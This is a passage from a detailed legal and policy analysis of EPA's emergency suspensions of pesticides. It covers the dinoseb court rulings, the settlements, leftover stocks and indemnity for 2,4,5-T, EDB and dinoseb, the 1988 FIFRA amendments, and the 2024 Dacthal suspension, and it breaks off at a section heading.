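The majority found some support in the history of the 1972 Act. A Senate committee had proposed that a district court's relief should last only until the suspension proceedings ended, but Congress let it last until the cancellation case ended. The Justice Department replied that the change affected how long a stay could last, not whether a court could take the case. It thought the change was a compromise between two Senate committees that wanted to avoid repeated lawsuits.

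Judge Norris, dissenting, called the majority's view a "tortured and hypertechnical reading of the statute". He could see no reason why Congress would let courts review an uncontested emergency order but not an uncontested ordinary one. The Justice Department agreed, arguing that paragraph 4 lets companies go to court while a hearing is pending because an emergency order hurts them before their case is heard. Congress had provided for "immediate review", but the growers sued six months after the order.

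Enslen had already reached the same conclusion in May 1987. He used Judge Harvey's comparison of an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order. He reasoned that the companies had in effect accepted the next step, the preliminary injunction, so it made no sense to let growers go back and challenge the restraining order. He also thought that Congress had deliberately given users a small role and that courts should defer to EPA's reading of the statute.

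Norris and Enslen seem right about what Congress meant. The majority's distinction depends on whether a new order formally replaces the old one, which is a weak reason for a large difference in legal rights. It also fits the facts of the case poorly. Both trial judges wrote that EPA had entered a final suspension order on 30 October, but the Justice Department, which would have gained from pointing to a new order, said only that the existing one had become final.

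The majority has a stronger argument on fairness. If the companies drop out, nobody independent ever checks whether there was an emergency or whether EPA weighed the costs properly, and the companies can drop out for reasons unrelated to either question. But the same is true of an ordinary suspension, which no court can review if the companies do not contest it. And under paragraph 4 users can sue only if a registrant agrees, so even on the majority's reading they depend on a company to get into court.

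The majority's rule also makes the emergency route less attractive to EPA. If EPA had begun an ordinary suspension of dinoseb on 7 October and the four companies had still given up on 30 October, the ban would have started about three weeks later than it did, outside the Northwest's main growing season, and the growers could not have challenged it in court. The emergency order left EPA open to a lawsuit until it finished the cancellation case in June 1988. But EPA could not have known that the companies would give up so quickly, and they would have had more reason to continue in an ordinary case.

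The farmworkers and the AFL-CIO asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling on judicial review, partly because they feared it would discourage EPA from using its emergency power. The Justice Department told the Court that the ruling was clearly wrong but did not warrant its review, since no other appeals court had considered the question. The Court declined the case in 1989. The ruling therefore binds trial judges in the western states that the San Francisco court covers. The contrary decision by Enslen, a trial judge in Michigan, binds no other court.

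### Enslen's second reason

Enslen also dismissed the Michigan case because the gladiolus growers had not first used the remedies available from EPA. Courts usually require this so that an agency can correct its own mistakes and develop a factual record. The growers had never tried Subpart D, which EPA had described to Enslen as a "safety valve" for cases like this one, in which a judgment based on a pesticide's main uses turned out to be wrong for a small one.

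According to EPA, the growers had missed other chances as well. They could have filed a brief in the October hearing, urged a company not to withdraw, asked EPA about other weedkillers, or asked Michigan to apply for an emergency exemption that would let them use one. Some of these suggestions are unrealistic for people who learned of the hearing only after it was over. Still, by their own account, the growers had talked to manufacturers, state officials and state legislators, and went to EPA only at the last minute.

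Enslen found no sign that applying to EPA would have been futile. As far as he knew, every grower who had asked for a change to the dinoseb order had received one, but EPA had refused the Northwest growers' request for green peas and snap beans eight weeks earlier. The mistake does not help the gladiolus growers' case, since they had not applied, but it made the process for changing the order look more reliable than it was.

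### How much did EPA need to know about the Northwest?

The appeals court also upheld Redden's conclusion that EPA had acted arbitrarily. According to the Justice Department, the majority held that EPA was wrong not to investigate local losses that looked minor on a national scale.

The ruling makes sense because the danger of spraying dinoseb is probably similar from crop to crop, while the benefit can be very different. A soybean grower may have several other weedkillers and a raspberry grower none. If EPA adds up all the risks and benefits in the country, the total can favour a ban even though dinoseb's benefits outweigh its risks on some crops. EPA had treated the uses of 2,4,5-T and ethylene dibromide separately, and it accepted the same logic for dinoseb when it allowed the Palouse growers to continue using it.

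The growers also seem to have been right that they lacked good substitutes. In June 1988, when EPA reached a settlement that let some growers use up leftover stocks, its spokesman Al Heier said that no other herbicide could treat the weeds affecting certain plants in the Northwest (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). Oregon State University researchers only began looking for a replacement for dinoseb on snap beans in 1987, because they expected to lose it, according to *Weed Control in Snap Beans* by Braunworth, Curtis and colleagues. They tested herbicides that growers could already use on the crop and others that would need a new registration.

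But the ruling requires a lot of an agency in an emergency. Farmers used dinoseb on dozens of crops in many regions, and EPA would have had to find out which small groups depended on it before protecting anyone. In the aldrin case, the appeals court in Washington had let EPA put off that kind of study even though EPA had held a hearing. One reason to be stricter about dinoseb is that nobody had spoken for its small users before the order, whereas the Department of Agriculture had spoken for aldrin's.

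EPA also had some time. It had known about the tests long enough to issue a warning before the ban, and could have used some of that period to ask growers and the Department of Agriculture which crops had no substitute for dinoseb. EPA might reasonably have worried that asking would reveal its plans and lead farmers to stock up, but farmers would have gained little from that unless they broke the law, because the order banned use as well as sale.

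A bigger problem is the evidence Redden used. EPA decided in October on what it knew then, but he judged the decision partly on material that growers and others had assembled by April. Any emergency decision will look badly informed by that standard. Judge Harvey had also admitted outside evidence about 2,4,5-T, but within weeks of the order, and he upheld EPA.

A more sensible rule would let EPA act on national figures in an emergency and then require it to look at local evidence soon afterwards, whether or not growers could have discovered that evidence earlier. The Subpart D process for dry peas came close to this and took about ten weeks. If EPA had given the other growers a hearing on the same terms, they might have had an answer from the agency by the end of April and a much weaker reason to sue. The Justice Department thought the appeals court was wrong on this part of the case too,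 but did not ask the Supreme Court to review it.

### A stay, with no conditions

Although the growers won the argument about benefits, the appeals court overturned Redden's injunction. It held that he could stay the order but had no power to add his own restrictions on how people used dinoseb.

This is a natural reading of the word "stay", and it also makes practical sense. A judge who has held a two-day trial is in a poor position to decide what protective equipment workers need or how long they should keep out of a sprayed field. EPA has staff who do that work, and it can put the rules on the label.

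However, a judge who finds that EPA went too far must choose between leaving in place a ban the judge thinks is unlawful and restoring the old terms of use, without the precautions that the new evidence calls for. That could make judges reluctant to grant a stay, which would help workers. But if a judge did grant one, workers could be less protected than they were under Redden's injunction.

A judge seems able to limit a stay to particular crops and places. The Justice Department's *Brief For The Respondent In Opposition*, filed in a later case about dinoseb's cancellation, says the appeals court found the order arbitrary only for certain crops in the Pacific Northwest. A judge would have to rely on EPA to add safety conditions. EPA could, for example, write them for the growers who had won through its reconsideration procedure, as it did for the Palouse.

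### The farmworkers' case for the ban

The courts spent most of their time on what growers would lose. The workers who sprayed dinoseb and those who entered the fields afterwards were most at risk, and they had strong arguments for stopping every use.

Dinoseb could permanently deform a child's brain or spine, which no payment can undo. Growers might lose a large part of a crop, and some might go out of business, but money can make up for much of that. Enslen rejected the gladiolus growers' claim of irreparable harm on related grounds, since financial loss does not normally count as irreparable when a court considers a preliminary injunction.

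Milder measures would not have protected the workers. EPA Administrator Lee Thomas said that women of childbearing age, even in "state-of-the-art protective clothing", would have "no effective protection" against possible birth defects. The Los Angeles Times' *Frightening Tale of Dinoseb Is Rule, Not Exception* (1988), an opinion piece arguing for a stronger pesticide law, cited this statement in criticizing EPA's compromise for the Palouse. If clothing could not protect women who applied dinoseb, the only safe course was to keep them away from it.

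EPA's condition stopped women under 45 from applying dinoseb but not from entering treated fields, although Thomas had warned of exposure "during or shortly after field application". It did not protect men from sterility. Women under 45 also lost the work of applying dinoseb so that its use could continue. According to the opinion piece, workers as young as eight would be entering fields of blackberries, cucumbers, lentils and other crops that summer.

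The piece also claims, citing sources within EPA, that a "political firestorm" followed the suspension and that members of Congress from the Northwest pressed Thomas to reverse it. That may be true, but Thomas approved the dry pea exception on the recommendation of a judge who had held a hearing. The piece is less reliable on the lawsuit. It says Redden found EPA arbitrary for allowing dinoseb on some crops and not others, but the Justice Department, which defended the case, says he faulted EPA for knowing too little about the benefits.

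The farmworkers could also object to who bore the risk. Growers and food companies received most of the benefit, and consumers faced no hazard. In Michigan, most certified applicators were apparently growers, so those who gained from dinoseb also took much of the risk. This was less true on farms that hired workers to spray or pick. FIFRA's risk-benefit test compares total harm with total benefit, and Congress did not tell EPA to give extra weight to harm that falls on people who get little in return.

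The workers had even less chance than the growers to be heard. Neither group could demand a suspension hearing. At first this did the workers no harm, because a ban that protects them stays in place when the company stops contesting it. But when the growers went to court, only EPA defended the ban, and Redden had lifted it for four groups of crops before any farmworker became a party.

The growers' best reply is that Congress told EPA to weigh benefits and made no exception for birth defects. To ban dinoseb on raspberries, EPA had to decide that the harm was likely and severe enough to outweigh raspberry growers' losses. The farmworkers had a good case that it was, even with those losses fully counted. But EPA had not counted them in October 1986, so the courts never had to decide whether a properly informed EPA could have banned dinoseb on every crop.

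## Closing the case: settlements, leftover stocks and compensation

EPA never decided that question at a hearing either. An emergency suspension keeps a pesticide off the market only until EPA finishes the cancellation case, where the agency is supposed to test its evidence fully. The cases against 2,4,5-T and dinoseb ended when the last companies gave up, and EPA closed the one against ethylene dibromide (EDB) use by use. EPA also had to store and destroy millions of gallons of banned chemicals and settle claims from their former owners. The expected cost was more than four times what it spent on its whole pesticide program in a year.

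### Almost six years for 2,4,5-T and silvex

The suspension hearing on 2,4,5-T opened in April 1979 before a panel of an economist, a scientist and a water-resources expert. The Press reported that forty people had asked to testify and that the hearing would probably end in late July. But the companies withdrew, so the panel never ruled and the ban stayed in force.

The hearing on EPA's proposal to cancel the remaining uses began on 14 March 1980. By 13 November, according to a transcript from EPA (1980), the record had reached page 6,875, and the case still had four years to run. On 11 October 1984 the presiding judge gave Union Carbide, one of the companies still in the case, 30 days to say whether it wanted to go on defending the two herbicides. Union Carbide and the others withdrew, and EPA cancelled every registration on 2 January 1985. (Wendy Wagner puts the final step in the spring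 of that year.)

Neither side had much reason to hurry. EPA already had its ban on using 2,4,5-T on forests, pasture and rights-of-way, and the companies could still legally sell it for rice and rangeland. The ban had immediately stopped about three-quarters of the use without a hearing, while the hearing process kept the remaining quarter legal for years.

The delay also undermines the cost calculations behind the 1979 orders. EPA estimated that a two-year ban would cost forestry $10 million to $39 million. At the same yearly rate, a ban of almost six years would have cost $29 million to $114 million. Foresters probably adapted, so the true figure may be lower, but the ban lasted much longer than the one EPA had weighed.

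Wagner blamed the delay on the science. Nobody could run a study to settle whether tiny doses over several decades harmed people, so both sides could always find scientists to support them. She thought a manufacturer with the burden of proof was bound to lose such a case. That may be right, but the manufacturer can keep selling the product until it loses.

EPA also held up its review of a related chemical, 2,4,5-trichlorophenol, while the case ran. It had opened that review in August 1978 because the chemical might cause cancer and harm fetuses. In May 1985 it told the companies to send new data on dioxin contamination and birth defects, and they responded by giving up most of their products without a hearing.

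### Ethylene dibromide, one use at a time

The EDB uses that lasted longest were ones EPA had not treated as emergencies. Fruit shippers were supposed to stop fumigating with EDB by 1 September 1984, but they continued to treat citrus for export until the end of the 1988–89 harvest. EPA may have allowed for exports when it amended its cancellation notice in April 1984.

The September deadline was therefore less effective than it first appeared. It ended the domestic trade, where states and shoppers were already pressuring shippers, but not the exports, which were worth the most money.

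EDB's papaya registration ended separately in March 1987, when its holder gave it up, and a temporary residue limit for mangoes expired that September. In 2000, EDB was still legal for fumigating vaults and for quarantine treatment of nursery plants.

### The dinoseb settlement

Closing the dinoseb case took 20 months. Most of the registrations lapsed because nobody requested a cancellation hearing. Six companies requested hearings, for fewer than 40 products. Four of the companies later dropped out, and the other two, Drexel Chemical and Cedar Chemical, settled.

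According to the Justice Department, the two companies agreed to cancellation and promised not to defend dinoseb, or to assist or acquiesce in anyone else's attempt to keep it registered. In return, EPA agreed to let growers use stocks existing on 7 October 1986, under protective conditions, and set out how it would compensate the companies and dispose of what was left. The deals depended on the EPA Administrator signing a final order that the parties had drafted.

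EPA and the companies then jointly asked the judge for an accelerated decision, which a judge can issue without hearing evidence if no important fact is in dispute. The judge agreed. The American Frozen Food Institute, a trade association of food processors, objected and asked for "a full, public cancellation hearing". Administrator Lee Thomas refused and signed the order on 10 June 1988.

Thomas relied on the old rule that a registration lapsed every five years unless its holder agreed to continue it. Cedar and Drexel, the only remaining registrants, had promised not to, so he thought further debate was pointless.

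This was a weak argument. Ferguson and Gray (1989) point out in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* that EPA had not used the five-year rule since 1976 and had left it out of the regulations it issued in May 1988, a month before Thomas's decision. (Ferguson was general counsel of the pesticide industry's trade association and Gray was an EPA lawyer.) Thomas's argument was also partly circular. The companies could not consent because EPA had made them promise not to.

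### Why growers could not force a hearing

Thomas had a better argument in *McGill v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about Mirex, an insecticide used against fire ants. EPA had begun hearings on Mirex in July 1973, which produced more than 13,000 pages of transcript over three years. In May 1976 the manufacturer, Allied Chemical, transferred its registrations to the Mississippi Authority for the Control of Fire Ants. Four months later the Authority offered to give up the registrations and phase out production if EPA suspended the hearings indefinitely. EPA accepted, over objections from the Department of Agriculture. Mirex users then asked the court to make EPA finish the hearings.

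Judge Alvin Rubin admitted that Congress had not considered the question and that either answer was plausible. The court had to work out, "at least in part intuitively", how Congress would have voted.

Rubin traced the origin of the users' right to a hearing. Edwin Crosby of the National Canners Association had proposed it to a Senate subcommittee in 1972. Senator Allen worried that a manufacturer might be forced to keep producing, and Crosby's answer, about the small uses of DDT, assumed the company was still making the pesticide. Rubin concluded that users had only the rights Congress had expressly given them. Otherwise, any user could insist on a long and expensive hearing, even if the company and EPA had settled the day after the notice.

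The users' best point was that this hearing was mostly over. Rubin accepted that finishing it might take little time and cost the registrant nothing. But their argument would have applied equally to a case that had barely begun. He also noted that EPA had not yet received all the evidence, so the agency had not stopped just before reaching an answer.

The court also said that users could apply for a Mirex registration themselves, even without a factory, and use the old transcripts as evidence. This was fairly realistic for Mirex, since a state body set up to control fire ants had recently held the registrations. It was much less realistic for dinoseb, because growers would have needed a manufacturer and the last two had promised not to help.

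The dinoseb growers tried a narrower argument in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*. They told the Supreme Court that they wanted only a "competent risk assessment" before EPA cancelled dinoseb, not a hearing on whether it should. They pointed out that FIFRA required EPA to publish an analysis of the effect on farming when it took "any final action" on a cancellation.

The Justice Department replied that the growers had earlier asked for a full hearing, and that FIFRA offered no other way to collect evidence for a cancellation order. It argued that the duty to publish an analysis applied only after a hearing, since otherwise EPA would need new findings for every registration that lapsed because nobody objected.

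The growers had already lost in the lower court. Judge Redden, who had lifted the suspension for their crops in 1987, dismissed this case and said that EPA would have won anyway. The appeals court in San Francisco upheld the cancellation in a short order in March 1989 and gave its reasons that September.

Although a hearing could not have put dinoseb back on sale, the result is odd given the same court's earlier ruling on the suspension. Growers could have a judge examine EPA's evidence for the temporary ban even after the companies had stopped contesting it, but once the companies had surrendered, EPA no longer had to weigh the evidence for the permanent ban at all.

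### Using up what was left

When EPA cancels a pesticide, it may let people sell and use existing stocks if this is consistent with FIFRA's purposes and will not cause unreasonable adverse effects. EPA has been generous in routine cases. Its notice on cancelled registrations (EPA 2000) generally let dealers and users sell or use their stocks until they ran out, as long as they followed the approved label, except where EPA had already imposed tighter restrictions or had found a significant potential risk.

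Although dinoseb was under an emergency order, the 1988 cancellation order let growers in the Pacific Northwest use leftover stocks on certain crops in the 1988 and 1989 seasons. Dry pea growers had already used it in 1987 under EPA's first exception to the emergency suspension, so some farms were allowed to spray for three seasons after EPA had decided it could not wait for a hearing. Farmworkers and environmental groups supported the cancellation but asked the courts to strike out the part of the order that allowed this use. The appeals court refused to stop the spraying while the case was pending, and then upheld this part of the order.

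The usual reason for letting people use up leftover stocks, according to Ferguson and Gray, is that spreading a small amount thinly across the country may do less harm than collecting it all in a few places to store and destroy. Stored 2,4,5-T, silvex and EDB had already caused concern. Ferguson and Gray also report the objection that it makes little sense to call a pesticide an imminent hazard and then let people use the rest of it.

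The objection is stronger for dinoseb than for most chemicals. Dinoseb mainly harmed the people who sprayed it or worked nearby, so every gallon used could expose someone, however thinly farmers spread it. EPA also limited the use to one region. The better defense of allowing it there is that growers in that region had the fewest substitutes, so they benefited most. The courts had criticized EPA for not making this kind of local judgment in 1986.

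### Who paid for the stocks

Congress added compensation, called indemnity, to FIFRA in 1972. Manufacturers, dealers, farmers and anyone else holding a pesticide that EPA had both suspended and cancelled could claim for the resulting losses. Farm pesticides sell in a short season, so a sudden ban could leave holders with large stocks they could no longer sell or use. EPA also had to accept suspended and cancelled pesticides for disposal if a holder asked.

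Ferguson and Gray report that claims for 2,4,5-T, silvex and EDB came to more than $30 million, and that the government expected to pay up to $40 million for dinoseb. Disposal was much more expensive, at an estimated $195 million or more for all four pesticides. EPA's pesticide program had a budget of about $60 million a year. The government eventually paid most of the early claims from other funds, but EPA's budget was at risk until Congress stepped in.

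| | 2,4,5-T and silvex | EDB | Dinoseb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 28 February 1979 | 30 September 1983 (soil); 3 February 1984 (grain) | 7 October 1986 |
| Time from first order to final cancellation | 70 months | No single date: 41 months for papaya, over five years for export citrus, two uses still legal in 2000 | 20 months |
| Hearing | Suspension hearing abandoned; cancellation hearing began in 1980 but produced no decision | None on the emergency orders | Suspension hearing abandoned; no evidence heard on cancellation |
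| Leftover stocks | EPA disposed of most of 1.4 million pounds of granules and 35,000 gallons of liquid | Growers could use their own stocks; EPA stored others for years | Limited use in the Northwest until 1989; EPA collecting 3 to 5 million gallons |
| Compensation | Part of more than $30 million in claims, shared with EDB | Part of the same total | Up to $40 million expected |

The rules gave EPA a financial incentive not to suspend pesticides. It owed no indemnity if it cancelled a pesticide without suspending it, even though people kept using the pesticide throughout the case, but it could owe indemnity for all unsold stock if it first suspended the pesticide to protect them. The House Committee on Government Operations made a similar complaint in its 1987 report, *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*.

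The rules also gave companies little protection against mistakes by EPA. A company could claim indemnity only if EPA went on to cancel the pesticide. If EPA suspended a product and the company then won the cancellation case, it could sell its stock again but could not claim indemnity for the sales it had lost in the meantime.

Indemnity gave companies a reason to settle, because accepting cancellation got them paid for stock they could not sell. Indemnity claims also helped EPA locate leftover stocks, which nobody had to report to the agency until 1988.

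### What Congress changed in 1988

At a 1987 hearing, Representative Synar said that paying to dispose of EDB was already taking money from EPA's work on other unsafe pesticides. He asked why taxpayers should reimburse manufacturers of dangerous pesticides when they did not do so for any other industry. Congress was also about to speed up the retesting of older pesticides, which was likely to lead to more bans and more compensation claims.

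Congress first moved compensation payments to the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury fund for claims against the government, in its spending law for fiscal year 1988. The dinoseb settlement came during that fiscal year, so EPA could promise to compensate the companies without risking its own budget. This may have made it easier to settle. President Reagan signed the permanent changes on 25 October 1988, four months after the settlement.

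Under the new law, farmers and other end users still receive indemnity automatically from the Judgment Fund, but manufacturers receive it only if Congress specifically appropriates the money. After a suspension or cancellation, whoever sold a dealer the pesticide must give the dealer a refund, unless the seller warned in writing at the time of sale that it would not. The government may compensate a dealer only if the seller gave no such warning and has gone bankrupt.

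Ferguson and Gray expected companies to find it hard to sell many pesticides without promising a refund, which would favour companies with enough money to make the promise believable. It seems sensible for manufacturers to bear the cost of refunds, because they know more about their products' risks than farmers or dealers do. But this is harder on small companies that sell older pesticides, which were the most likely to fail modern tests.

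Congress also made the industry responsible for most disposal. It let EPA order recalls, a power the agency had not clearly had before, and required anyone holding a suspended or cancelled pesticide to report it. It made breaking EPA's storage and disposal rules illegal.

The government still pays part of a manufacturer's storage costs after a recall. It pays nothing until the manufacturer submits a storage and disposal plan. Once the pesticide is cancelled, the government pays the full cost while EPA considers the plan, and half for the first year after approval. It then pays nothing for three years, and a quarter after that until a disposal permit or another solution is in place. This schedule gives the manufacturer a reason to submit a plan quickly and EPA a reason to respond.

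The changes protected EPA's budget but removed one of a manufacturer's main reasons to accept a suspension. Without guaranteed payment for its stock, a company with large unsold stocks has more to gain from contesting the order. EPA did not issue another emergency order until 2024, against Dacthal, so for decades nobody could see whether companies would fight harder.

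## Using the power again after 38 years: Dacthal, 2024

EPA next used its emergency power on 2 August 2024, when Administrator Michael Regan signed an order suspending every registration of Dacthal. Growers sprayed this weedkiller on the soil when planting, mainly for crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. Its only manufacturer was AMVAC Chemical Corporation, a subsidiary of the California pesticide company American Vanguard. Seventeen days after Regan signed, AMVAC offered to give up its registrations, even though the 1988 law had ended manufacturers' guaranteed payment for unsold stock.

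EPA based the order mainly on a study it had received two years earlier. Because AMVAC gave up so quickly, no judge had to decide whether a hazard EPA had known about for that long could be an emergency.

### A study more than six years late

By 1999 EPA had seen signs that Dacthal affected the thyroid gland in rats. The thyroid makes hormones that a fetus needs for its brain to develop. In 2013 EPA ordered AMVAC to supply more than 20 studies, including one comparing thyroid effects in pregnant rats and their fetuses. AMVAC missed the January 2016 deadline. American Vanguard's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to investors, stated that EPA had requested nearly 90 studies in total and that the company had completed the vast majority.

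In April 2022 EPA gave notice that, because of the missing data, it would suspend the technical-grade product from which AMVAC made its weedkillers. AMVAC contested the notice but submitted the thyroid study that August. EPA published its assessment of the risks to workers and neighbours in May 2023. On 22 August 2023, almost 16 months after the notice, it suspended the technical product because other studies were still missing. AMVAC supplied them, and EPA lifted the suspension in November.

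A suspension for missing data ends when the data arrive, so EPA had to let AMVAC resume making a weedkiller that the agency already considered dangerous. EWG, an environmental advocacy group, complains in *EPA emergency order immediately suspends all uses of highly toxic weedkiller DCPA* (2024) that AMVAC kept selling Dacthal (DCPA is short for its chemical name) for nearly ten years before it complied, and that EPA then allowed the product back after three months. EWG calls the 2023 suspension a de facto temporary ban, but that is probably too strong, since the suspension applied to the manufacturing ingredient and growers could still use the finished product.

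### What the study found

In the study, fetal rats had lower thyroid hormone levels when their mothers received 1 milligram of Dacthal per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest dose that did not affect the fetuses was 0.1 milligrams. The mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at 10 milligrams. EPA estimated that some workers who handled Dacthal took in as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, so a pregnant worker could receive more than twice the dose that affected fetal rats without noticing any effect on herself.

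EPA expressed the risk as a margin of exposure:

margin of exposure = highest dose with no effect on fetal rats ÷ estimated dose a person receives

The EPA wanted a margin of at least 100 between the no-effect dose and a person's exposure, allowing a factor of ten in case humans are more sensitive than rats and another ten for differences between people. With a no-effect dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, a person could take in at most 0.001. A margin below 1 means that someone receives more than the no-effect dose, and a margin below 0.1 means that they receive more than the dose that changed the hormones.

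EPA calculated margins of 0.065 to 150 for people who mixed, loaded or sprayed Dacthal using the best protective equipment available, and considered the risk too high in 37 of 39 situations. For people who entered a field on the day of spraying, the margins ranged from 0.08 to 5.6. The label required people to stay out for only 12 hours, but most jobs in the field remained too risky for more than 30 days. Neighbours at the edge of a field had margins of 0.4 to 1.

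EPA's press release gave a much lower figure, saying some pregnant workers could receive four to 20 times the dose the agency considered safe. EPA seems to have used the rats' no-effect dose as the safe level and left out the margin of 100.

Some of EPA's assumptions were cautious. For example, its estimate of spray drift from aircraft assumed a wind of 10 miles an hour towards the neighbours throughout the spraying. But even if EPA had overestimated the worst exposures tenfold, the lowest margin for handlers would rise only from 0.065 to 0.65.

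American Vanguard objected that EPA had relied on one relatively new rodent study and had acted on potential harm, without any reported cases of harm. The evidence that fetuses are much more sensitive than their mothers does come from one study, but earlier studies had found thyroid effects in animals of different ages. EPA (2024) later referred to "robust studies that all demonstrate thyroid toxicity".

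The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that Dacthal did no harm. Changes in fetal thyroid hormones can lead to low birth weight, and to a lower IQ and poorer motor skills that might not be obvious at birth. A doctor who saw these problems years later would have no reason to suspect a weedkiller, so EPA might have waited indefinitely for reported cases. With dinoseb, EPA could point to workers who had been poisoned, but for Dacthal it had to extrapolate from rats.

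### The legal test

EPA assumed that cancellation would take at least 18 months and a suspension hearing about four months, a figure it took from Judge Harvey's 1979 decision on 2,4,5-T. The four-month estimate is reasonable, since the aldrin suspension took two months and the chlordane suspension almost five.

EPA also used Harvey's five factors, but it organised its finding of an imminent hazard around them, while Harvey had used them to decide whether there was an emergency. EPA then dealt with the emergency in a few paragraphs, calling that decision "even more preliminary" than the one on imminent hazard. Most of the facts were the same for both, but an imminent hazard alone would have supported an ordinary suspension. Only the emergency finding allowed EPA to act before AMVAC had a hearing, so one might have expected EPA to explain that finding more fully.

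EPA waived the formal reviews by the Secretary of Agriculture and the Scientific Advisory Panel. It did consult the Department of Agriculture informally about how growers used Dacthal and what they could use instead, according to its Q&A on the ban.

### Growers' losses, crop by crop

In *Love v. Thomas*, the dinoseb case, the appeals court had faulted EPA for ignoring small groups of growers with no good substitute. That court covers California, where growers relied on Dacthal most. This time EPA assessed every registered use, to the extent it had information, and cited the case as authority for its "rough and ready balancing."

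| Crop | Benefit of Dacthal, according to EPA | Alternatives | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bok choy, collards, kale | High | Other weedkillers and more hand-weeding | Up to 20% of gross revenue |
| Green onions and leeks in California | High | Hand-weeding, or fields with fewer weeds | Substantial, from lower yields and more labour |
| Broccoli, Brussels sprouts, cabbage and cauliflower grown from seed | Medium | Other weedkillers and more hand-weeding | About $40 an acre (1% of revenue), or over $700 (9%) without enough labour |
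| The same four crops grown from transplants | Low | Other weedkillers | Little |
| Dry bulb onions and shallots | Low | Pendimethalin, another weedkiller | None from early weeds |
| Strawberries, other vegetables, sod and ornamental plants | Low | Other weedkillers | Little, since few growers used Dacthal |

EPA also looked at what growers were willing to pay. Dacthal cost $113 an acre, while other weedkillers for broccoli and similar crops cost $4 to $90, so its buyers must have found it hard to replace. The loss for California's green onion and leek growers came partly from the state not having registered pendimethalin for either crop. Growers in other states already used it on green onions because it was cheaper and worked better.

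This is a much better answer to the dinoseb ruling than EPA could have given in 1986. It also answers the objection about the season. Northwest growers used dinoseb mostly in spring, but California growers plant broccoli and related vegetables and spray Dacthal all year, so a hearing at any time would have left some workers exposed.

The last step of EPA's reasoning is less convincing. EPA acknowledged that some growers might stop growing these crops, but emphasised that consumers would hardly notice, because the vegetables are traded internationally and prices were unlikely to rise. If prices do not rise, growers absorb the whole cost. EPA was entitled to decide that permanent harm to children outweighed a 20 percent loss on bok choy, and that seems right given the exposures it had calculated. But it never made that comparison for bok choy or for California leeks, and a grower who wanted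 to sue would probably have started with that omission.

### Why AMVAC's own halt was not enough

AMVAC told EPA in April 2024 that it had stopped selling Dacthal until the agency approved a safer label. A company that has already stopped selling has a good argument that no emergency remains, but EPA acted anyway. It reasoned that growers still had Dacthal and could legally use it under the old label, that the agency could not verify or enforce AMVAC's promise, and that AMVAC could start selling again at any time.

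American Vanguard's accounts support EPA's point about leftover stock. The company expected to refund $11.8 million to US retailers and growers for returned Dacthal. At $113 an acre, that was enough Dacthal to treat about 100,000 acres, and it was still in the supply chain or on farms four months after the company stopped selling it. Retailers rather than growers may have held much of it, but the voluntary halt did not cover retailers' sales either.

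By May 2024 AMVAC was also proposing to sell Dacthal only in California and Arizona, for radishes and crops related to cabbage. Growers would spray it in narrow bands from ground equipment, at least 200 feet from homes, and never over transplanted crops. EPA accepted that these restrictions would deal with the risks to neighbours and to people entering treated fields, leaving only the people who mixed, loaded and sprayed the product at risk.

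For workers handling Dacthal, spraying in narrow bands raised the margin of exposure to between 32 and 41. The labels AMVAC proposed in April and May also limited how much Dacthal each person could handle in a day, which brought the margin to 98, almost exactly EPA's target. EPA rejected the limit as unenforceable. A worker might mix and load the product, clean the equipment and dispose of the leftovers, and existing record-keeping rules did not require anyone to track how much each person handled.

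That is a sensible reason to refuse a label, but a weak reason to find an imminent hazard. Even without the daily limit, a margin of 32 means a worker would take in about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram a day, roughly 320 times less than the dose that affected fetal rats. Courts expect harm to be more likely and more severe for a suspension than for a cancellation, yet EPA used its usual target of 100 and concluded that no practicable restrictions would avoid an imminent hazard. Elsewhere, in a passage on neighbours, the order gives the target as 30 instead of 100, possibly by mistake. At 30, AMVAC's label would have passed for handlers without any daily limit.

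EPA had a much stronger case against the existing label, under which some people could receive more than the dose that harmed the rats. Approving a new label would not have affected containers that growers already had. EPA could have suspended the old product and let AMVAC argue for the new label afterwards, much as it had allowed dinoseb back on dry peas under conditions. Its order left that possibility open, but AMVAC did not pursue it.

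### Can a two-year-old hazard be an emergency?

AMVAC gave EPA the thyroid study in August 2022. EPA calculated the exposures by May 2023 and issued the emergency order more than 14 months later. American Vanguard pointed out that EPA had held the study for over two years, and said that further studies might have eased the agency's concerns if there had been time. The company's argument implies that EPA, having already waited two years, could have waited another four months for a hearing.

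EPA's delay in acting on a known hazard does not matter much under Judge Harvey's definition of an emergency, because a woman in the early weeks of pregnancy in August 2024 was in as much danger as one in August 2022. EPA would probably have won on this point in court, where it would only have had to show a rational basis for its decision.

But FIFRA also requires that the emergency leave no time for a hearing first, and EPA had time for one. On 27 March 2024 it wrote to AMVAC that it was considering cancellation or an emergency suspension. If EPA had begun an ordinary suspension that day, the process would have ended on 26 May at the pace of the aldrin case, or on 22 August at the pace of the chlordane case. If it had begun when it published the exposure assessment in May 2023, the process would have ended by October 2023 even at the chlordane pace. AMVAC would have had its hearing, and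 workers would probably have been protected sooner.

Judge Harvey's comparison with a temporary restraining order makes the objection to EPA's delay look stronger, because courts are often reluctant to grant an urgent order to someone who has waited months to ask for it. The delay suggests that the harm is not urgent. But that reasoning does not fit this case, because it was EPA that waited while farmworkers and their children were in danger. If a court had struck down the order because EPA was slow, the agency's delay would have harmed the workers a second time.

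EPA did not answer the objection directly in the order. It described its long discussions with AMVAC and said it had taken time to collect information on Dacthal's benefits. The dinoseb ruling gave it good reason to collect that information, but its analysts had already looked up data on weedkiller use and prices in February 2023. In its press release, EPA blamed the overdue studies and said suspending or cancelling a pesticide was "resource and time intensive", partly because of FIFRA's procedures.

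The overdue studies explain most of the delay before August 2022, although EPA waited more than six years after the deadline to threaten a suspension. The delay over the next two years had other causes. EPA spent about nine months analysing the study and more than a year discussing restrictions with AMVAC, while growers kept spraying under the old label. The talks were reasonable, since they led AMVAC to drop most uses on turf and propose a far safer label. But EPA could have begun an ordinary suspension at the same time, so that AMVAC could not gain by prolonging the talks.

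EPA might have preferred the emergency route by then because AMVAC had contested the notice about missing data for well over a year. EPA could expect it to contest an ordinary suspension as well, while Dacthal stayed in use.

### How the case ended

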